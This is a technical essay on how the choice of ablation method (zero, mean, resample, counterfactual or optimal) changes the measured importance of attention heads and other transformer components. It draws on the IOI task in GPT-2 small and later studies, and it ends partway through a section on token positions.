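# How the choice of ablation method changes the measured importance of transformer components

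## What ablation measures and the choices it involves

Ablation tests which parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. The experimenter overwrites the output of one part while the network is running, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much worse the answer gets. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, use ablation mainly on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how ablation displaced the easier method of reading the weights of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. These weights show which words each head draws on, and early work treated them as explanations. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that drastically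 different weights could produce identical predictions. After that, more researchers turned to removing heads and measuring the result.

"Removing" a head from a trained transformer means replacing its output with some other value, because later parts of the model still use that output as input. The experimenter has to choose the replacement value, along with several other things, and these choices affect which heads come out as important.

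### What a head produces

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has fourteen tokens, counting the comma, and each occupies one token position. At every position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature uses. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. All components read from it and add their results back, but the stream itself does no processing.

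Components come in two main kinds. An MLP block (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. An attention head carries information between positions, and it does so in three steps. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head first computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every position. It then mixes these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that position $i$ takes from position $j$. Last, it computes its output for position $i$:

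$$h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the model adds their outputs, so an experimenter can overwrite one head's output without changing the others in that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of coming next.

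The ambiguity comes from the subscript $i$. A head produces a separate output vector at every position of every prompt. Running 100 prompts of fourteen tokens through GPT-2 small therefore gives a 100 × 14 × 768 array for a single head, or 1,400 vectors. "Ablate the head" could mean overwriting all 1,400 or only the 100 at the last position, and the vectors could all get the same replacement or each get their own.

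### The ablation effect, and what to measure it in

Suppose the experimenter has settled all that. The ablation effect of a component $c$ is then a subtraction:

$$E(c) = m(M) - m(M_{c})$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_c$ is the same model with $c$ ablated, and $m$ is a measure of performance, averaged over prompts. A large positive effect means the model does much worse without the component, and a negative effect means it does better.

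Three measures are common. Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of one chosen wrong token, here "Mary" minus "John". Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better, and the effect of an ablation is the rise in loss. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit. These measures can give very different results. In an invented example with a three-word vocabulary and two heads, head A adds 2 to the logit of both names, and head B subtracts 2 from the logit of "John".

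| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Head A ablated | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Head B ablated | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

Measured by logit difference, head B has an effect of 2 and head A has none. Measured by loss, A has almost five times the effect of B (0.98 against 0.20). Measured by accuracy, only A has an effect. All three rankings are correct, because head A is necessary for finishing the sentence with a name but doesn't help choose which name.

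Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference most when the measures conflict, mainly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference scores about 1 regardless of what other heads contribute, whereas a head that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that the logit difference can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

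### The IOI task

Most of the examples in this literature come from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject (S) and occurs twice, at positions labelled S1 and S2. Mary is the indirect object (IO). The model makes its prediction at the last position, labelled END. A program generates the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with everyday places and objects and with names from a list of 100 English first names. These words are all one token long so that positions line up across prompts.

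GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability for the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The most likely explanation is that its accuracy measure requires "Mary" to beat every other token, not just "John".

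To ablate a head on this task, researchers need prompts that match the originals but lack the answer. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The sentence is grammatical and still needs a name at the end, but no name repeats, so no name is the correct answer. A head's output on these prompts contains the generic part of its work without the part that solves the task. Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages over these prompts. They chose not to average over the IOI prompts themselves because a name repeats in every one, so the average would have kept the information that there is a duplicate.

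The choice of matched prompt affects which components the experiment can locate. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda changes only the second clause, so that "John gave the bag to" becomes "Mary gave the bag to" and the right answer changes to "John". Because both versions contain a repeated name, the experiment can locate the components that carry information about which name is repeated, but not those that detect that the sentence calls for a name at all.

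### Finding a circuit and testing one

This sort of work usually aims to find a circuit, a subset of the components or of the connections between them that is thought to carry out the task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, whose core works in three steps. At S2, Duplicate Token Heads use information from S1 to signal that the name has occurred before. At END, S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to reduce the attention that later heads, the Name Mover Heads, give to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes two Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct name less likely and so have negative effects.

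Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploratory and confirmatory uses of ablation. In exploratory work, the experimenter ablates one component at a time across the model to see which ones matter. In confirmatory work, the experimenter already has a circuit and intervenes on many components at once to test it. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, leaving 87% of the original value. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

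Even in exploratory work, the choice of metric can change which components are detected. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, intervened on each head of GPT-2 small in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. With matched prompts, they detected one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads when the metric was probability and both when it was logit difference.

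### Six choices

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes six choices that an experimenter makes before applying any metric.

Granularity is the size of the parts being ablated. Researchers have divided transformers into layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, the separate inputs of each head, single neurons, and features that other software extracts from the activations.

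Next, the experimenter decides whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component, and ablating it changes what every later component reads. An edge is the connection from one component to one later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can ablate an edge by replacing the earlier component's term only in the copy that the later component reads. This separates cases that node ablation cannot tell apart. For example, if ablating head A changes the output of head C, A might act on C only through a head B in between, or it might feed C directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. The experimenter can also ablate whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.

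The third choice is the replacement value, which can be zeros, an average, the component's output on another prompt, or activations disturbed by random noise. The fourth is whether to overwrite the component at all token positions or only at specific ones.

The fifth choice is the direction of the patch. The experimenter can run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and write in values from the matched ("corrupt") prompt, which destroys the signal, or run it on the corrupt prompt and write in clean values, which restores the signal. The two directions can give the same head different scores even when the prompts and metric are the same, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose heads A and B feed a component C, and the logit difference is 3 when C works and 0 when it doesn't (invented numbers). If C needs both heads, corrupting A in a clean run lowers the logit difference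 by 3, but restoring A in a corrupt run has no effect because B is still corrupt. If either head is enough for C, corrupting A has no effect because B is still clean, but restoring A raises the logit difference by 3.

The last choice is the set, either the circuit or everything outside it. Set and direction together determine what would count as success.

| Prompt | Intervention | Applied to | A good circuit should |
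|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Destroy the signal | The circuit | Break the behaviour |
| Corrupt | Restore the signal | The circuit | Bring the behaviour back |
| Clean | Destroy the signal | Everything outside | Keep the behaviour |
| Corrupt | Restore the signal | Everything outside | Leave the behaviour absent |

Of the two tests in the middle rows, restoring the circuit inside a corrupt run is more lenient, because the restored clean signal can leak onward through connections outside the circuit. The choice of which set to ablate also changes how big the "important" part of a model looks. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), destroying only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 3 4B, but the circuits that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large and spread out.

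The six choices allow at least 384 combinations, counting only the options that Miller and colleagues list as examples. Some combinations make no sense (writing in zeros will not restore a signal), but many do, and published studies differ in which they use. Miller and colleagues classified seven earlier studies. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) factual recall, Wang and colleagues IOI, and Conmy and colleagues (2023) how to automate the search for circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a model completes Python documentation, Hanna and colleagues (2023) how one compares numbers, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) how one recalls which sport an athlete plays.

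| Study | Granularity | Nodes or edges | Replacement value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Nodes | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Paths to find, nodes to test | Mean | Specific | Destroy | Outside |
| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupt prompt | All | Destroy | Outside |
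| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Nodes | Clean prompt | Specific to find, all to test | Restore | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupt prompt | All | Destroy | Outside |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupt prompt | Specific | Destroy | Outside |

No two rows are the same. (The classification of the Heimersheim and Janiak test is uncertain, because an appendix of the same paper describes it as ablating everything outside the circuit, which does not match the table.) The rows for Wang and Conmy differ in four of the six columns. If one of those methods ranked a head near the top and the other ranked it near the bottom, any of the four differences could be the reason, and each would have to be ruled out before drawing a conclusion about the head. The last two rows differ only in token positions, but one study is about numbers in GPT-2 and the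 other is about athletes in Pythia 2.8B, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of token positions either. By varying these choices, Miller and colleagues got faithfulness scores above 100% and below 0% for the same IOI circuit that had scored 87%.

Some of the choices have a defensible answer. A circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested on edges, and one specified at certain positions should be tested at those positions. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues see no method that is clearly correct in general, and recent papers differ in the methods they use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both use averages to ablate what lies outside the circuit, the second neuron by neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether components are necessary by setting their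 outputs to zero, and repeats the main experiments with averages as a check. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ablates edges with activations from the corrupt prompt in every arm of its circuit-size comparisons. This makes the arms comparable with one another, but the paper's edge counts still can't be compared with the neuron counts in the other papers.

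## Choosing the value that replaces the component's output

Researchers have replaced a component's output with at least seven kinds of value. In the table, $h(x)$ is the component's output on prompt $x$ at one token position, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the reference set, the prompts used to compute averages and obtain substitute outputs.

| Ablation | Value written in place of $h(x)$ | Depends on $x$? |
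|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Gaussian noise | $h(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | Yes |
| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(X')]$ | No |
| Resample | $h(X')$, with $X'$ a random prompt from $\mathcal{D}$ | No |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ a matched prompt | Yes |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(\pi(X'))]$ | No |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathcal{L}(M(X; a), M(X))$ | No |

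The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Researchers usually add it to the token embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream, and it spreads from there. Counterfactual ablation is a form of resample ablation in which the other prompt differs from the original only in the words that matter for the task. Counterfactual mean ablation averages the component's output over such prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with their three-name sentences. Researchers can compute a separate average for each token position or share one across positions.

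*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the method in the last row. $M(X; a)$ is the model's prediction when the component outputs the constant $a$, $M(X)$ is its ordinary prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. The constant $a^*$ is the value of $a$ that minimizes this difference on average.

The last column separates what Li and Janson call total ablation from partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement doesn't depend on $x$, so it carries no information about $x$. Noise and counterfactual ablation are partial because they keep some of that information. A noisy vector still resembles the original, and $h(\pi(x))$ reflects the sentence template, the place and the object that the two prompts share.

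### What zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps

A head's output on any prompt is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average:

$$h(x) = \mu + (h(x) - \mu)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes only the deviation, the part that varies from prompt to prompt.

An invented example shows how much the replacement value can matter. Mary and John are each the correct answer in half of a set of IOI prompts, and the metric is the correct name's logit. Head A adds 5 to the logits of both names on every prompt. Head B adds 2 to the correct name's logit only.

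Under zero ablation, head A has an effect of 5 and head B an effect of 2. Under mean ablation, head A has no effect, because its average output is the same as its output on every prompt. Head B's average output adds 1 to Mary and 1 to John, so the correct name gets 1 instead of 2, an effect of 1. Switching from zero to mean ablation therefore reverses the ranking of the two heads.

The same two heads give different numbers again under resample and counterfactual ablation, and under logit difference.

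| Replacement | A, correct logit | B, correct logit | A, logit difference | B, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Resample, averaged over draws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Counterfactual, names swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

With resampling, half the draws come from a prompt with the same correct name and change nothing. The other half move the 2 to the wrong name. The counterfactual prompt always moves it there, because its answer is always the other name.

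Zero, mean and resample ablation agree about both heads when the metric is logit difference. A little algebra explains why. Suppose the metric is a linear function of the head's output, $m(x) = w(x) \cdot h(x) + \text{rest}$, where $w(x)$ is the direction that raises the metric on prompt $x$. The effect of zero ablation is then $\mathbb{E}[w \cdot h]$, the effect of mean ablation is $\mathbb{E}[w \cdot (h - \mu)]$, and subtracting one from the other leaves

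$$E_{\text{zero}} - E_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot \mu$$

So zero and mean ablation agree if the head's average output is close to zero or has no net effect on the metric. Logit difference meets the second condition here, because raising both names equally leaves it unchanged, and favouring Mary raises it on as many prompts as it lowers it. The two methods may therefore agree because of the metric rather than because of anything about the head.

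Real transformers are at best roughly linear in a head's output, and often not even that, so ablation methods disagree by more than a constant term.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage the model's prediction. Deletion removes information that the component normally supplies. Spoofing inserts false information, which can either make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or conflict with the other components' outputs, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

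Head B can illustrate deletion and the first form of spoofing. Suppose, in another invented case, that Mary and John are the only possible next words and only head B's output distinguishes them. The full model gives the correct name a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. Replacing B's output with zeros or the mean gives the two names equal logits, so the probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.57. With resampling, half the draws leave the loss at 0.13 and the other half make the model favour the wrong name, for a loss of 2.13, so the average loss rises by 1.00. All three methods delete the same information, but resampling raises the loss by 0.43 more because it supplies the wrong name half the time.

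Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a real model, Pythia 2.8B, when they tested how it recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced activations everywhere with averages, the model got about a third of the answers right, as random guessing would. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right. A score that far below chance means that the replacement supplied a wrong answer.

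Mean ablation can also spoof later components. Suppose a head outputs a single number, +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later MLP block uses only the number's size, not its sign. Without ablation, that size is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, which the head never produces, and this may disrupt the block's computation. If it does, mean ablation will rank the head as important. But replacing the output with +1 on every prompt would do no damage, so the model doesn't need any prompt-specific information from the head.

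The usual argument against zero ablation is that zeros can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. Miller and colleagues prefer means and resampling partly for this reason. Li and Janson consider the argument too imprecise. Components depend on one another so tightly that overwriting almost any of them produces a combination of activations that would never occur naturally. This does no harm if later components respond to the new value as they did to the old one. A normal output can also do more damage than zeros, as the wrong name does for head B in the resampling example.

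### Optimal ablation and the lowest loss gap

An experimenter who wants to measure deletion can sensibly choose the replacement that adds the least spoofing. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed, at best, without the component. They measure performance by how close the ablated model's predictions are to the full model's. The average distance between the two sets of predictions is the ablated model's loss gap.

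Optimal ablation has the lowest loss gap of all replacements that are independent of the input, and the proof is short. Let $g(a)$ be the loss gap when the component outputs the constant $a$ on every prompt:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathcal{L}(M(X; a), M(X))$$

Now take any total ablation method. It writes in some value $A$, which may be fixed or random but is independent of the prompt $X$. Consider only the cases in which $A$ happens to equal a particular $a$. Because of the independence, the prompts in those cases have the same distribution as prompts in general, so the average loss over them is $g(a)$. The method's overall loss gap is the average of these values, $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$. By definition $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$, and an average of numbers that are all at least $g(a^*)$ is itself at least $g(a^*)$. Hence

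$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$$

This argument relies on the replacement value being independent of the prompt, so it applies to zero, mean, counterfactual mean and resample ablation, but not to noise or counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

Mean ablation uses the best constant when the prediction is a linear function of the component's output and the loss is squared distance. For a scalar output $h$ with mean $\mu$, the best constant $a$ minimises $\mathbb{E}(h - a)^2$, which equals the variance of $h$ plus $(\mu - a)^2$ and is therefore smallest at $a = \mu$. The mean can be a worse choice the further the later layers are from linear, and there is no upper bound on how much worse.

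No formula gives $a^*$ for a transformer, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For attention heads, they train the input to the head's final matrix $W_O$, which restricts the constant to vectors the head itself could write into the residual stream.

The theorem is about the size of the gap. It doesn't guarantee that ranking components by their smallest gaps puts them in the right order, so that has to be tested with experiments.

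### How the replacements compare on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks on IOI prompts. They used KL divergence to measure how far each ablation moved the model's predicted probability distribution from the original. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so even the Negative Name Mover Heads can count as important by this measure.

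They used counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison, with random distinct names in place of the original ones, because they consider it the best of the older methods at isolating the effect of deletion. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the 156 components in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median) | Average gap |
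|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, zero ablation's gap is nine times that of optimal ablation, and its ranking agrees least with the counterfactual ranking. Mean and resample ablation match the counterfactual ranking equally well, even though resampling produces larger gaps, as it did for head B. Taking the mean over counterfactual prompts barely changes the correlation (0.833 against 0.825), which is a little surprising given how carefully Wang and colleagues chose their averaging prompts. But they were concerned with the few heads that detect a repeated name, and a correlation over 156 components could easily miss an effect on those heads.

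The last two rows show that the two methods disagree mostly on components that matter a lot under counterfactual ablation, which are the ones researchers usually care about. For half of the components, the optimal gap is at least 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the mean optimal gap over all components is only 12% of the mean counterfactual gap (0.0035 against 0.0296). The half on which the methods nearly agree can therefore account for at most 13% of the total counterfactual gap. The rank correlation of 0.907 doesn't show this concentration because it gives all 156 components equal weight.

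Agreement with counterfactual ablation also doesn't prove that a method is accurate. Li and Janson argue that counterfactual ablation includes some spoofing and that optimal ablation may be the better measure even where matched prompts exist. If so, a perfect method would score below 1 in this table. The figures also come from one task and one 2019 model, with a metric that responds to constant contributions. Logit difference would not capture some of those contributions, so zero ablation might look less odd under that metric.

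A second experiment in the same paper compares optimal ablation with Gaussian noise. It uses causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues developed in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. The experimenter disrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores one part of the model to its clean state, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Meng and colleagues disrupted the subject by adding noise to its token embeddings. Li and Janson replaced those embeddings with an optimal constant and tested both versions on GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family.

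The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so noise removed less of the subject. Noise also spread the fact's measured location over many layers, while the constant concentrated it in a few. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, but with noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% there. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered more with noise, averaging 7.0% compared with 1.7% for the constant. Li and Janson consider the more concentrated result more precise, which is plausible, but nobody knows the fact's true location in this model.

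### A model with a known answer

It is easier to check whether a replacement value gives the right answer when the transformer's algorithm is known. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Miller and colleagues used a Tracr model called X-Proportion, which outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

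The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP block, but the program uses only the first MLP block and the second head. One edge runs directly from the input to the second head. It carries both the letter at each position and the position itself, but the head uses only the position.

Suppose an experimenter ablates this edge with activations from another input (z, w, w, y, x). The letter at the fourth position changes from x to y, but the position information is preserved. Because the head uses only the position, the output stays the same and the edge has no measured effect. Replacing the activations with zeros removes the position along with the letter, so the output changes and the edge has a measured effect.

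Conmy and colleagues had used X-Proportion to grade three circuit-finding algorithms. Their answer key listed the edges that are necessary under zero ablation, but all three algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered the key. When Miller and colleagues replaced the key with the edges that are necessary under resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three got perfect scores.

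So even with complete knowledge of the program, there are two correct circuits. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. The edge belongs in the circuit only if working out the position is part of the task. For IOI, they likewise recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names.

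Li and Janson, by contrast, call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense" because it is the only total ablation method that answers their question about the best achievable performance.

X-Proportion is a good test of this claim because optimal ablation also gives two results there. If the experimenter trains a separate constant for each position, the best constants can reproduce the position signals, so ablating the edge has no effect. A single constant for all positions removes the position information, and the edge then matters. Li and Janson use separate constants when they ablate single components and a shared constant when they test circuits. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether position counts as information before using their method to find the best value.

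The choice of reference set also changes the measured importance. On IOI prompts, the best constant for head A adds 5 to both names, so A appears unimportant. If A is active only where a sentence calls for a name, the best constant would be much smaller on ordinary text, where most sentences continue with something else, and A would appear important. Li and Janson accept in an appendix that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is the correct one.

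Recommending zero ablation also has problems. Zero ablation counts head A's constant contribution, which is what somebody asking why the model outputs a name at all would want. Li and Janson would attribute the whole difference between the zero and optimal gaps to spoofing, but for head A this seems wrong, or at least unhelpful, because supplying that constant is all A does. However, zero ablation also counts any disruption the zeros cause in later layers, and its score doesn't separate this from the effect of losing the constant. Replacing the head's output with its average over ordinary text would be better for this purpose, because it would remove most of the push towards names while keeping what the head contributes to every kind of sentence.

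Miller and colleagues therefore seem right that no single replacement value is correct for a set of prompts. Optimal ablation is the best choice for one purpose, measuring how much the model depends on the information a component supplies about the individual prompt.

### Zero against mean ablation in newer models

Most of these numbers come from GPT-2, and results on newer models are mixed. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence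 of a pair.

In five of the models, the performance drops under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain this by the size of the mean activations. In the five models with high correlations, the means were around 0.0001 or less, so replacing an output with its mean was almost the same as replacing it with zero. In GPT-2 XL, the means were often well away from zero. This explanation fits the formula above, in which the difference between the two methods is proportional to $\mu$, but it doesn't account for Gemma's lower correlation.

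However, the agreement may be less informative than it seems. The paper describes the replacement as the mean over the activations of all units in all layers, which could be one number for the whole model rather than a separate mean for each unit. Such a number can be close to zero because positive and negative activations cancel, even if many individual units have large means. In that case, the correlation of 0.99 is between zero ablation and something very close to it.

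Zero ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for randomly chosen control units. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. The drop for the selected units was about the same under both methods, but the drop for random units was more than three times as large under mean ablation, so most of the difference between the two groups disappeared. If mean ablation replaced every unit's output with the same number, this makes sense for a model like GPT-2 XL, because it would set many units to values they rarely take. These results don't show whether the same is true of attention heads, whose average outputs may be far from zero in the same models.

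Studies of heads in recent models often rely on zero ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set as few as five heads to zero in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. This lowered performance on a targeted skill, such as mathematics, by up to 60% and left unrelated skills largely intact. The selectivity is some evidence against spoofing, since zeros that broke the later layers should have damaged every skill. But Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", whose removal harms many skills at once, and they suggest that these heads perform core computations. Removing a head with a large constant output that later layers rely on would give the same result. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

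The problem is clearer in *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), a study of how training for reasoning changes a model's heads. The table shows scores for two reasoning models after zero ablation of small groups of heads, mostly five to ten. AIME'24 and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME'24 | GPQA | AMC |
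|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 30.0 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 40.0 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | Reasoning heads | 53.3 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | Heads from a trivia circuit | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the trivia heads hurt mathematics performance far more than removing the reasoning heads. The trivia heads seem unlikely to store the knowledge for all these tests. A model that had lost only its scientific knowledge would still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, so a score of exactly zero suggests that it stopped producing usable answers. Perhaps the heads do something that all text requires, or perhaps replacing their outputs with zeros disrupted the later layers. In the larger model, removing the reasoning heads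 raised the AIME'24 score by 13.3 points, which shows that a single zero-ablation result can establish little about what a head does.

Zero and mean ablation gave the most sharply different results in a small, unreplicated experiment posted on an internet forum. Its author looked for the head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that drives a software-extracted feature for repeated words. Zero-ablating one head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but mean-ablating it raised the activity by 7%. The author concluded that the apparent link between the head and the feature was an artefact of zero ablation.

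That may be right, but mean ablation may instead have preserved the head's signal that a word is repeated. The averages came from the same prompts as the test, and all of them contained a repeated word. If the head signals the repeat in much the same way each time, that signal is part of its average. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over IOI prompts for this reason. Averaging over prompts without repeats could distinguish between the two explanations.

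### What speaks for each value

Zero ablation takes the least work to run because it needs no reference set, and it can be used on any text. This makes it useful for a first pass over a large model, provided that a less disruptive method then confirms the heads it identifies. It is also well founded in one situation, when the model was trained with dropout that switches off whole components at random. The rest of the network then learns to work without them, so zero comes to mean "no information". Li and Janson point out that retraining an existing model this way doesn't help much, because it produces a different model that spreads its work over more components to guard against losing any of them.

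Gaussian noise also needs no matched prompts, and it can disrupt one phrase while leaving the rest of the sentence alone. But the experimenter has to choose how much noise to add, because too little leaves information behind and too much takes the model far from its normal range.

Mean ablation requires one pass over the reference set and is a good default for studying what varies between prompts. The result depends on the reference set, whose prompts should share the features that the experimenter wants to take for granted and differ in the ones under study.

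Resample ablation inserts only values that the component actually produces, so it avoids the in-between values that make averages risky. It works best when all prompts have the same structure. Li and Janson found that it gave relatively low losses on a task whose prompts all follow one template ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"). Losses were relatively high on IOI, where a randomly chosen second prompt usually differs from the first at nearly every word position.

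Counterfactual ablation solves this by matching the prompts word for word, and it is hard to improve on for narrow questions about one or two words. But for many questions, no such match exists. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position. Swapping two steps in a set of directions changes most positions, and a misspelled word may split into more tokens than the correct one. Even where a match is possible, somebody has to design a new one for each task.

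Optimal ablation is most informative when the gap is small. If a single constant does as well as the component's real output, the model doesn't need that component to provide information about the individual prompt, regardless of the zero-ablation result. But the method requires a separate round of training for every component. The trained constant may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, in which case a small gap shows only that the model could do the task without the component. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

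## Ablating all token positions or only one

Some studies replace a head's output at every token position, others only at the last position or at positions picked in advance. The importance ranking of heads can depend on this choice, because a head's output at the last position affects the prediction through different paths in the model than its outputs at earlier positions.

### Two routes to the prediction

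Call the final position $T$. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream there, which is a sum:

$$x_T = e_T + \sum_c c_T$$

Here $e_T$ is the embedding of the last token and $c_T$ is the output of component $c$ at position $T$. One of the terms is $h_T$, a head's output at the final position. If $h_T$ points in a direction that raises the logit of "Mary", it raises that logit directly. It can also change the outputs of later components that read it at position $T$.

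The head's output at an earlier position $j$ isn't in this sum. The head adds $h_j$ to the residual stream at position $j$, and only a later attention head can move it from there towards $T$. If that later head has attention weights $A'$ and matrices $W'_V$ and $W'_O$, its output at $T$ includes the term

$$A'_{Tj}\, W'_O W'_V\, h_j$$

The later head therefore passes on a transformed copy of $h_j$, scaled by the attention weight $A'_{Tj}$. The vector $h_j$ can also change this weight, since heads compute their attention weights from the residual stream. Some signals need two or three such moves between positions to reach the end of the prompt.

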